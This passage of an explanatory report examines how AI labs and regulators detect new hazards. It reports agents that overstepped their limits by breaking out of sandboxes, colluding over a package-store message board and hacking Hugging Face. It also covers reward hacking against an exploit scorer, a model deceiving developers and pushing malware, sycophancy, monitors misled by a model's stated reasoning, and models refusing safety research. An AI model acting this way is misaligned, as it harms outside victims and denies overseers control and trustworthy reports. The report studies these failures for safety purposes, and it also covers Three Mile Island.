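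Whether this was a new hazard depends on how narrowly one defines hazards. The institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". But researchers had worried for years that an AI system might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, and the institute itself says such deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. The incident was the first clear real-world example the institute had seen of an AI system doing this without specific prompting. The case is closer to the open-air gas explosion than to a hazard nobody had imagined.

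### Replaying the incident

The institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), Anthropic calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as a model reliably acting as intended and respecting the limits it has been given.

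During the test, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as if they were characters in the exercise. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. An agent on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

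When given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every replay, even when given all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the other six models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm.

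An assessor can ask a model whether some action would be wrong thousands of times in an afternoon, but Mythos 5 would have passed such a test while failing in practice. A company that follows the OECD's prompts about misuse could therefore ask the right question and still get a reassuring answer.

The researchers then built a test from the incident, with 100 invented scenarios in which a model faces a difficult security challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The results show that the incident was not a one-off. Within about three months, a behaviour that the institute had found by accident had a name and a measured rate for eight models.

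Anthropic ran its own replays, based on a similar incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. The two sets of results agree about Mythos 5 but differ greatly on the newer models:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Took harmful actions (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

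The scenarios and definitions of harm were different, so we should not expect the columns to match. But a company that saw only the institute's figures would think the problem was nearly solved in the newer models, and a company that saw only Anthropic's would not. Even when a behaviour has a name and a test, the result depends heavily on which situations the testers build.

It is also unclear why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), while the institute cannot rule out that these models behaved well because they recognised the test. The newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of the institute's runs. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra's attacks may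 be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results from its software tools were fabricated.

As with drug trials, small tests can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If Mythos 5.1's true rate were 0.3 per cent, 43 runs would have only about a 12 per cent chance of showing even one case. The institute's July test found the problem partly because it happened to include 43 runs of the worst model.

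### What the audits before release had seen

Four of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left it open. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic writes that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

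The audits had picked up milder versions of the behaviour in these incidents. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic described such behaviour in its system cards, and therefore concludes that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of failure. The company knew about this kind of hazard but had badly underestimated how far a model would go.

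In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model the best-aligned it had released, but adds that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountain guide, whom clients hire to take them to more dangerous places. A more capable model is given longer tasks and more freedom, so a small fault can do more damage than a larger fault in its predecessor.

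IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. METR believes that most of the incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, so Anthropic's staff probably discovered many of them by working with the model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that took place before staff could use the model widely as an agent. Such a review should protect staff, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only after weeks of varied work.

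Searching old records has been useful but fallible. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude examined these more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

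Nobody could have searched 481 million transcripts by hand, and the search gives some reassurance that Anthropic has not overlooked dozens of similar break-ins. But the software looked for web addresses and other signs of internet access because the company already knew about that problem. The transcripts may also contain evidence of a hazard that involves no internet access, which this search would have missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to lead a systematic investigation after every serious incident. Outside investigators might look where the company's own staff would not think to.

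### Testing with no fixed target

Open-ended testing is supposed to fill this gap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has hired outside experts for such testing since 2022. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives them open-ended instructions and lets them explore the model as they like.

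Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted. People already knew that software could copy voices and that fraudsters could use it, but a product that did so by accident was a different problem. OpenAI built a safeguard and a new test for it. Earlier, open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, although those were familiar types of harm.

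OpenAI's procedure makes some room for findings that its existing policies don't cover. After a round of testing, staff decide whether a policy covers each example, and if none does, they consider writing a new one. But OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test and pick experts to match. Testers normally file each finding with a category and a level of risk, so they have little reason to report something odd that seems harmless.

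Anthropic has reported odd behaviour in its models whether or not it looked dangerous. For its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, it let two copies of the model talk to each other with no task. In nearly every conversation, they drifted towards expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. Nobody had trained the model to do this, and no list of hazards would have included it. The behaviour seems to have done no harm, but it showed that open-ended testing can find behaviour nobody expected if testers let conversations run long enough and record what they see.

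AI models now do much of this exploring. With Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user and the surroundings, another responds, and a third grades the transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri for their 100 scenarios. It can try far more situations than human testers could, but the grader needs instructions about what to score, such as deception or flattery. If all of the scores are low, probably nobody will read the transcript. A search that began without a list of risks can therefore end up limited to the ones the grader was told to score, much as China's checks for unexplained pneumonia became tests for two viruses.

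Tests for one problem sometimes reveal others. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but noticed that two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research. A laboratory that relied on these assistants would want to know about the refusals, which a report covering only sabotage would have left out. UK AISI regards the sabotage results as encouraging but preliminary, and plans to cover more scenarios.

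In September 2023, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on how far red teaming could identify new risks. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion. The participants, who came from universities, companies and government, thought red teaming was useful for known and medium-term risks but weak at identifying unknown or chronic ones. They recommended that rules not centre on red teaming or any other single method.

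These were opinions from one workshop, not measurements, and GPT-4o's voice imitation is a counterexample to the claim about unknown risks. The claim about chronic risks has held up better, since the voice imitation and the spiritual talk each appeared within a single conversation.

### Grouping real conversations

A developer can also study what its users do. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system that does this without categories set in advance. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model titles each group. Analysts browse the groups without seeing the conversations.

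Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts that was producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so staff reading conversations one at a time would probably have missed the network. It became visible when Clio grouped the accounts' conversations, which used prompts with a similar structure. When the harm lies in the pattern, grouping conversations with Clio serves the same purpose as the shop's engineer reading forty complaints together.

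Clio can miss rare events because it drops groups with too few users, to protect their privacy. For slow harms, the bigger problem is that it groups chats rather than users. Maria's chats would land in different groups, perhaps "plans for the evening", "tiredness" and "television", much as doctors filed practolol patients' symptoms separately under eyes, skin and bowels. To see her isolation, the company would have to summarise each user's whole year and group the users. That is technically possible, but it means watching individuals much more closely, and lonely people might reasonably object.

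Someone also has to judge that a group is worrying. The title "Users asking whether to cancel plans with friends" sounds harmless, and an analyst browsing several thousand groups would have little reason to look at that one more closely.

### AI incident databases

Companies are expected to consult public incident databases under the OECD's guidance and to draw on past incidents under the EU Code. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide what to include. Most entries are based on news stories, so the database depends on journalists and their sources, and it favours events with a date, a victim and a well-known company.

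The number of reports attached to an entry also reflects press coverage more than harm. On one page of the AI Incident Database, an entry on a Meta model that broke into another company's service during a test in August 2026 has three reports, while an entry from 2011 about defamation through a search engine's automatic suggestions has 27.

The database's submission rules make new kinds of incident harder to report than familiar ones. The editors accept a "variant", meaning a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, even if nobody has reported it elsewhere. Any other incident must already have appeared outside the database. This requirement probably keeps out a lot of invented or mistaken stories, but it also means that the database can seldom be the first place where a hazard appears.

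Grouping variants under the first known case saves readers from going through hundreds of near-identical entries, but it could also hide a new hazard that looks like an old one. For example, a report of a chatbot that gives bad advice might be filed with similar reports, even if this chatbot gives it only to users who have talked to it every day for months. The software that suggests related incidents compares the wording of reports, and it sometimes matches incidents that don't belong together. It lists the defamation case from 2011 as similar to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. The site asks readers to flag such mismatches.

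Østergaard's warning about delusions could not have gone into a database of this kind in August 2023, because it described no incident. The later cases could have been added once newspapers had covered them. For a developer that reads neither psychiatric journals nor newspapers, the database would still have been a useful second chance to learn about the risk.

Researchers looking for new categories in these files need to be careful how they sort them. Suppose a team has software assign 1,000 reports to 20 existing types of harm, and tells it always to choose the closest. Every report will fit somewhere, so the team will conclude that its categories are complete. If it adds a "none of these" option and has two people read the reports placed there, it may get 60, most of them badly written accounts of familiar problems. The few that remain are worth a call to the people who sent them in.

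## When a warning is recorded but not understood

Morton's operators had logged temperature problems in eight batches before the reactor exploded. Logs like theirs rarely show how people interpreted a warning or who decided that it could wait. A few incidents left memos, alerts and dated decisions that show where people failed to understand the warning. One of these incidents began at a nuclear power station in Ohio.

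### The same valve, 18 months apart

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor, later described the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The water in the reactor's own circuit heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of a tank called the pressuriser. All of this was normal, but the valve stayed open after the pressure had fallen, so the reactor kept losing water.

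The operators relied on a gauge that hid the leak. They had no direct measure of the water around the reactor core, and judged it by the level in the pressuriser. With the valve at the top of that tank open, the falling pressure let water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge read high even though the reactor was short of water. Crews were trained never to let the tank fill up, so they turned down the emergency pumps. At Davis-Besse the crew realised after about 20 minutes that the valve was open, and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at about 9 per cent of full power and suffered no serious damage.

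The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 started almost the same way. The plant lost its feed water, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by the gauge, turned down the pumps. But this reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

By then two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, had explained the danger in writing. Kelly told investigators, in a transcript held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that his unit made sure the parts of a plant designed by different departments fitted together. On 1 November 1977 he wrote a memo proposing clearer instructions about when operators may turn the pumps down. A colleague in the department that dealt with customers replied that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training. In February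 1978 a more senior engineer, Dunn, warned that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. The customer department worried that following Dunn's proposed instruction might fill the whole system with water and strain it, and in August it asked Kelly's unit to settle the matter. The company had not sent out any new instructions by March 1979.

On the four-stage test, the plant recorded the signal and Kelly recognised the hazard in less than six weeks, but the third stage failed. The memos reached the department that could write to power companies, but its staff were thinking about a different hazard, and nobody had the job of deciding between the two. Kelly and Dunn understood the event, but the people in control rooms who needed to understand it never saw their memos or Michelson's separate warning, which had reached both the regulator and the manufacturer.

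President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported that October. It concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes, but it traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and organisations' failure to pass on what they knew. It emphasised that Dunn had written his warning 13 months before the accident. It also found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about how plants were running, but had no systematic way of searching it for signs of danger. Government auditors had criticised the NRC for this in 1978.

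The NRC began by reviewing plants' event reports from 1976 to 1978 (NRC, 1980). Its safety advisers finished the review in September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC also created an office to analyse operating experience and made Michelson its first director.

The most lasting change was the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An independent review group had recommended something like it in 1978, but the NRC acted only after the accident. For each event, analysts ask how likely the core would have been to suffer damage, given what had already gone wrong. Take a relief valve that sticks open at full power. Suppose that crews would wrongly turn down the pumps half the time, and that one crew in five would then fail to find the open valve soon enough. The probability of core damage is

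P(damage | valve stuck) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

An event that scores at least 1 in a million counts as a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 counts as a significant precursor. The NRC later listed the 1977 Davis-Besse event as a significant precursor. The programme's first study, published in 1982, selected 169 of about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979.

Perrow defended the regulator by arguing that nobody could pick out the right warning from about 2,000 reports a year. The precursor score answers much of that argument, because analysts can read the highest-scoring reports first. It also works without a list of hazards, since analysts need to name only one harm, a damaged core, and can then rank any event by how close it came to causing that harm. But they also need to know what else would have to go wrong. If they had asked the manufacturer's customer department in 1978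 how often crews would misread the gauge, they might have got a reassuringly low estimate.

The score also suits sudden failures better than slow decay. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. Staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier. The NRC rated this a significant precursor too, but only after the workers had found the hole, because until then no safety system had failed and the analysts had nothing to score.

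### Testers who felt that something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to all users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

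Sycophancy was already a known hazard. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described models that echo their users' opinions, and in 2023 they showed that people who rate answers sometimes prefer a flattering one to a correct one. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, much as each of the four failures at Three Mile Island would have been harmless alone.

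Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests, gave the model to a small group of users and had experienced staff talk to it at length. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests that could affect the release decision measured sycophancy. The users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were uneasy about its tone and style, but nobody called it sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back the update, and it chose to release it.

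The user trial had the same fault as the pressuriser gauge. People enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so their ratings would rise as the model got worse. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company's safety tests could not correct the mistake, because most of the tests that could block a release were designed to detect harm by malicious users.

OpenAI watched early use and users' comments for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

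Unusually, the testers recorded their unease, and it reached the people who could stop the release, before anyone understood what it meant. Managers therefore had to weigh a feeling against numbers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks their biggest mistake was to go with the numbers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call, but it does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Managers can learn nothing from "slightly off" if testers say it about every new version, but if they had said it about only one of the five major updates since GPT-4o's launch, the remark was reason enough for a few more days of testing.

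Recognizing the problem then took two or three days of public use. That is extremely fast compared with asbestos or even practolol, and OpenAI could reverse the change in a day, which fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. Recognition was quick partly because flattery shows in a single reply, so screenshots are enough to convince people. The same two days of monitoring would have missed an effect like the one on Maria, whose companion chatbot agrees with her a little too readily for eight months.

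OpenAI promised two remedies. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, which is the usual way to turn a discovered hazard into a listed one. It also said it would block releases based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. The second promise is more useful for a hazard without a name, because a tester can object before anyone knows what to measure. But it is also harder to keep, because a manager who delays a popular update when three colleagues dislike its tone will have little evidence that the delay prevented harm, even if those colleagues were right.

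### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of the three. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company ran the models as agents in a sealed environment, without the usual filters against hacking. The agents could not reach the internet, but they could use a shared password to fetch approved software from an internal package store.

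In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble back to training runs in the spring. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package store, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. Four days later another agent, stuck on a similar task, worked out that other agents might read such files. What followed, in OpenAI's account, was this:

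| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who or what noticed | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Within a day others find such notes, and a message board grows up. | Nobody at the time | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI describes no response. |
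| 27 June | Agents probe the internal research network. | A general security monitor raises an alert. | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic brings down the store. | An alert during the outage | Responders find that someone has taken control of the store, and they repair it. Leaders do not grasp what the agents' messages mean. |
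| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board. | Nobody at the time | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that intruders broke in. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. | Hugging Face | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | Agents misuse accounts inside OpenAI's own systems. | The general security monitor | Responders trace the alert to ExploitGym, but see no link to Hugging Face. |
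| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had saved. | Staff at both companies, comparing records | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and stops the test. |

Sixty-nine days passed between the first note and the attribution. In that time, general-purpose monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, although nobody had set it up to look for disobedient AI. Like the UK institute's alarm about unusual data traffic, it reacted to odd network events regardless of the cause. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, early enough to prevent the break-in.

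Staff noticed each of the early signals, but their significance was lost afterwards. In late May a team saw both parts of the problem, the messages and the forbidden internet access, but apparently no action followed. On 27 June the responders again identified the message board correctly, but advised that the test could continue. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, although some of their own staff had described it the week before.

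The repair of 5 and 6 July shows that the leaders thought they were dealing with a faulty server. Staff rebuilt the store, removed the shared password, blocked the weak points and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Those steps were sensible for that problem. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents reached the internet again by another route. The model behind most of the activity had learned to use the first message board, which was open during part of its training, and wiping the server could not remove what it had learned.

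OpenAI later searched the records of millions of training and test runs, including the reasoning that models write down as they work. In one training run behind this model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common. Agents had contacted each other without permission at a fairly steady rate, but had increasingly used these contacts to share data they were not supposed to share. In some cases the training had rewarded such behaviour because the agent finished its task.

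The messages also contained a plain clue about the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Someone who compared the board with a list of the tasks in late June might have noticed this in an afternoon and asked what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly.

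Under the four stages, OpenAI had a recorded signal by 26 May at the latest. Staff partly recognised the hazard on 27 June, when they described the behaviour correctly but took it for a side effect of the test. Full recognition came on 20 July, partly thanks to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords that OpenAI found and had come across the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. When the companies saw each other's records, they could tell that they were looking at the same event. By then the agents had downloaded private code from Hugging Face, so action came too late to prevent real but limited harm.

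### Why nobody stopped the test

OpenAI's explanation is largely that its staff had no category for what they saw. It writes that what agents do can take "novel forms" that do not always fit the usual kinds of safety or security incident. This makes sense for 27 June, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and agents probing a network look like a test that is working. It also fits 5 July, when responders saw signs of an intruder and followed the usual security response. On this view, the procedure was sound, but staff had no concept of agents in separate tests working together.

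The explanation is weaker for late May. The internet access that the team saw was already forbidden, so nobody needed a new concept to see that an agent had broken a rule. Cheating by AI systems was also familiar. In 2016 OpenAI had published an example of it, and in its report OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem. Moussouris, whose firm helps companies deal with software flaws, made a similar point about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). She was struck that companies that had tested their agents for so long had not anticipated such behaviour, and surprised by how long they took to detect it.

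The on-call staff may have had no rule for when they had to stop a test or wake a senior colleague. The measures OpenAI has since announced suggest this. It is defining severity levels for model misbehaviour, with a set response for each, and deciding who may pause a test. Staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The 30-minute rule alone might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders could explain the probing as part of a hacking exercise, so they might have closed the alert as harmless. The new rules would probably catch the case because they list "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" among the things that staff must escalate, but that depends on a hazard OpenAI has named since the test. A broader rule, requiring staff to pause whenever agents use a tool for something its owners never intended,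 might have worked in June without the name. It would have covered agents using a package store as a message board.

A less charitable reading is that people had reasons to keep the test running. Stopping it would have wasted time and computing power, and someone would have had to justify the decision to colleagues who wanted the results. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found that someone had taken over the package store, which does not seem very cautious. But OpenAI does not say in its report why the on-call staff gave their advice, or whether anyone pressured them, so this reading rests on a general belief about how companies work. The incentives in training are better documented. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and admits that finding hidden shortcuts can be exactly what one wants from an intelligent agent, so staff who had spent months rewarding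 resourcefulness may have been slow to see it as a hazard.

The lack of a reporting rule probably explains more than the lack of a category. In late May and again on 27 June, employees saw agents doing something they weren't supposed to do, but no procedure required the employees to tell anyone who would treat it as urgent. The lack of a category mattered most on 5 July, when the right people finally looked at the problem but mistook it for a faulty server.

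### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. One of its claims is that its filters against dangerous hacking would have marked the high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is surely true, but the test's tasks consist of breaking into software, so the filters would also have flagged much of the honest work. A filter that reacts to hacking in general cannot pick out the agents that have attacked a real company.

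OpenAI also says that when it reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. It says that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI checked, and that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

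OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, and it describes some of them as preliminary. Suokas and Pyy's judges had the same advantage when they rated hazard studies against accidents that had already happened. A model's statements can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its 2026 incidents and found that those that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst case. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

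OpenAI had switched its safeguards off to see the most the models could do. It had good reasons, but this meant the company watched ordinary customers' requests more closely than it watched an unreleased model it was testing for hacking skill. Due diligence that starts with products and customers, as the OECD's does, could easily leave out a research test that no customer will see.

### The limits of the outside investigation

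OpenAI let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The groups read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Around 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat, and some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

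OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR and Redwood found that they more often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but wrongly feared that the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. A company that believes the agents wanted answers will try to prevent such attacks by hiding the answers better, but if it knows they were studying the scorer, it will also worry about what the scorer rewards.

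The main doubt about this investigation is its scope. OpenAI chose the dates and limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with Hugging Face. Greenblatt says this left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI investigated it, and whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They took no money for the work, and they praise OpenAI for sharing the agents' raw reasoning.

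All the missed warnings in May, June and early July therefore fall outside the period that outsiders examined. METR and Redwood can show what the agents were thinking on 8 July, but nobody independent has published an account of what the people were thinking on 27 June, which would be more useful for designing a better procedure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, questioned the engineers who had written the memos, which is how we know which department the warning about the pumps stalled in.

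### Whether the name helped others look

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its old tests for anything similar, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The earliest of the three dated from April.

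These discoveries did come from searching old records, and they show how much naming a hazard can help people find it. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises, knew that the internet connection was open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything either. A search with a definite target took about a day, after three months of routine due diligence had not uncovered the April incident.

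Anthropic's incidents differed somewhat from the one OpenAI had described. The most novel part of OpenAI's incident was that hundreds of agents had worked together without permission. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent working alone, and the connection was open because of a setup mistake. OpenAI's disclosure had in effect suggested a simpler search for tests in which a model reached the internet when it should not have. This search worked well because any such test would leave web addresses in the transcript.

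Finding the transcripts was also easier than understanding them. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to a failure in running the tests than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that it believed its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed them to continue. It regrets relying so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. Even with the hazard named and the records available, Anthropic took more than a month longer to recognise it. The September analysis required replaying the incidents as well as reading the transcripts.

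Meta's case became public in early August. During a hacking exercise, one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had got onto the internet and broken into another organisation's systems. Meta does not seem to have found this by searching its own records, because it told Gizmodo that it had learned of the incident from Irregular, which had also built that exercise. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the incident to the problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular has not explained how it found Meta's case. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular about the open connection, and Irregular then checked its work for other clients. OpenAI also reported a separate incident in one of Irregular's exercises that week.

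If that is right, the knowledge passed from Hugging Face to OpenAI, and then to Anthropic, Irregular and Meta, in about three weeks. Kelly and Dunn's warning had not reached the control rooms after more than a year. Public disclosure explains much of the difference in speed, because Anthropic would have had no reason to search its records if OpenAI had told only Hugging Face.

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute began the test in which agents attacked real people and organisations. Its staff can hardly have missed the news that other laboratories' agents had broken out of sealed environments, but this apparently did not make them reconsider a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Having a name for a hazard greatly helps someone who is searching old files for a match, but it helps less when someone has to recognise the same hazard in a routine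 test planned for tomorrow.

Other companies may still have incidents of this kind on file. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning whether Meta could detect unusual behaviour by its models as it happened, and asking who had authorised tests with reduced safeguards. Meta promised a full account of its incident, but Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, complains that Meta spent only fifteen words on the website its model had breached. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). When asked whether the same flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not go into details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind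 AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

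## How to measure what a process misses

Even if Irregular gave a full answer, it could count only the incidents it had found. Any tally of hazards has the same weakness. A company that reports 40 hazards may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth, and one that reports 10 may have a safer product or may have searched less thoroughly. To judge a process, somebody has to estimate how many hazards it missed. Several methods can do this, and they could also settle parts of the argument about lists.

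### Overlap between independent teams

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same reasoning works for hazards. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in a product. Another team, working separately, finds 15, and 10 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 15 are half of the total, so there are 30:

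N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hazards each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 25 different hazards, so they missed about 5.

The formula assumes the teams are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a product has 20 obvious hazards and 20 obscure ones, and each team finds 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. On average each team finds 20 hazards, and 16.4 of these are found by both, so the formula gives an estimated total of about 24. The teams would conclude they had together missed one hazard when they had missed 16. Teams with the same training are especially prone to this error because they find the same things obvious. A hazard that neither team could have thought of has no effect on the estimate.

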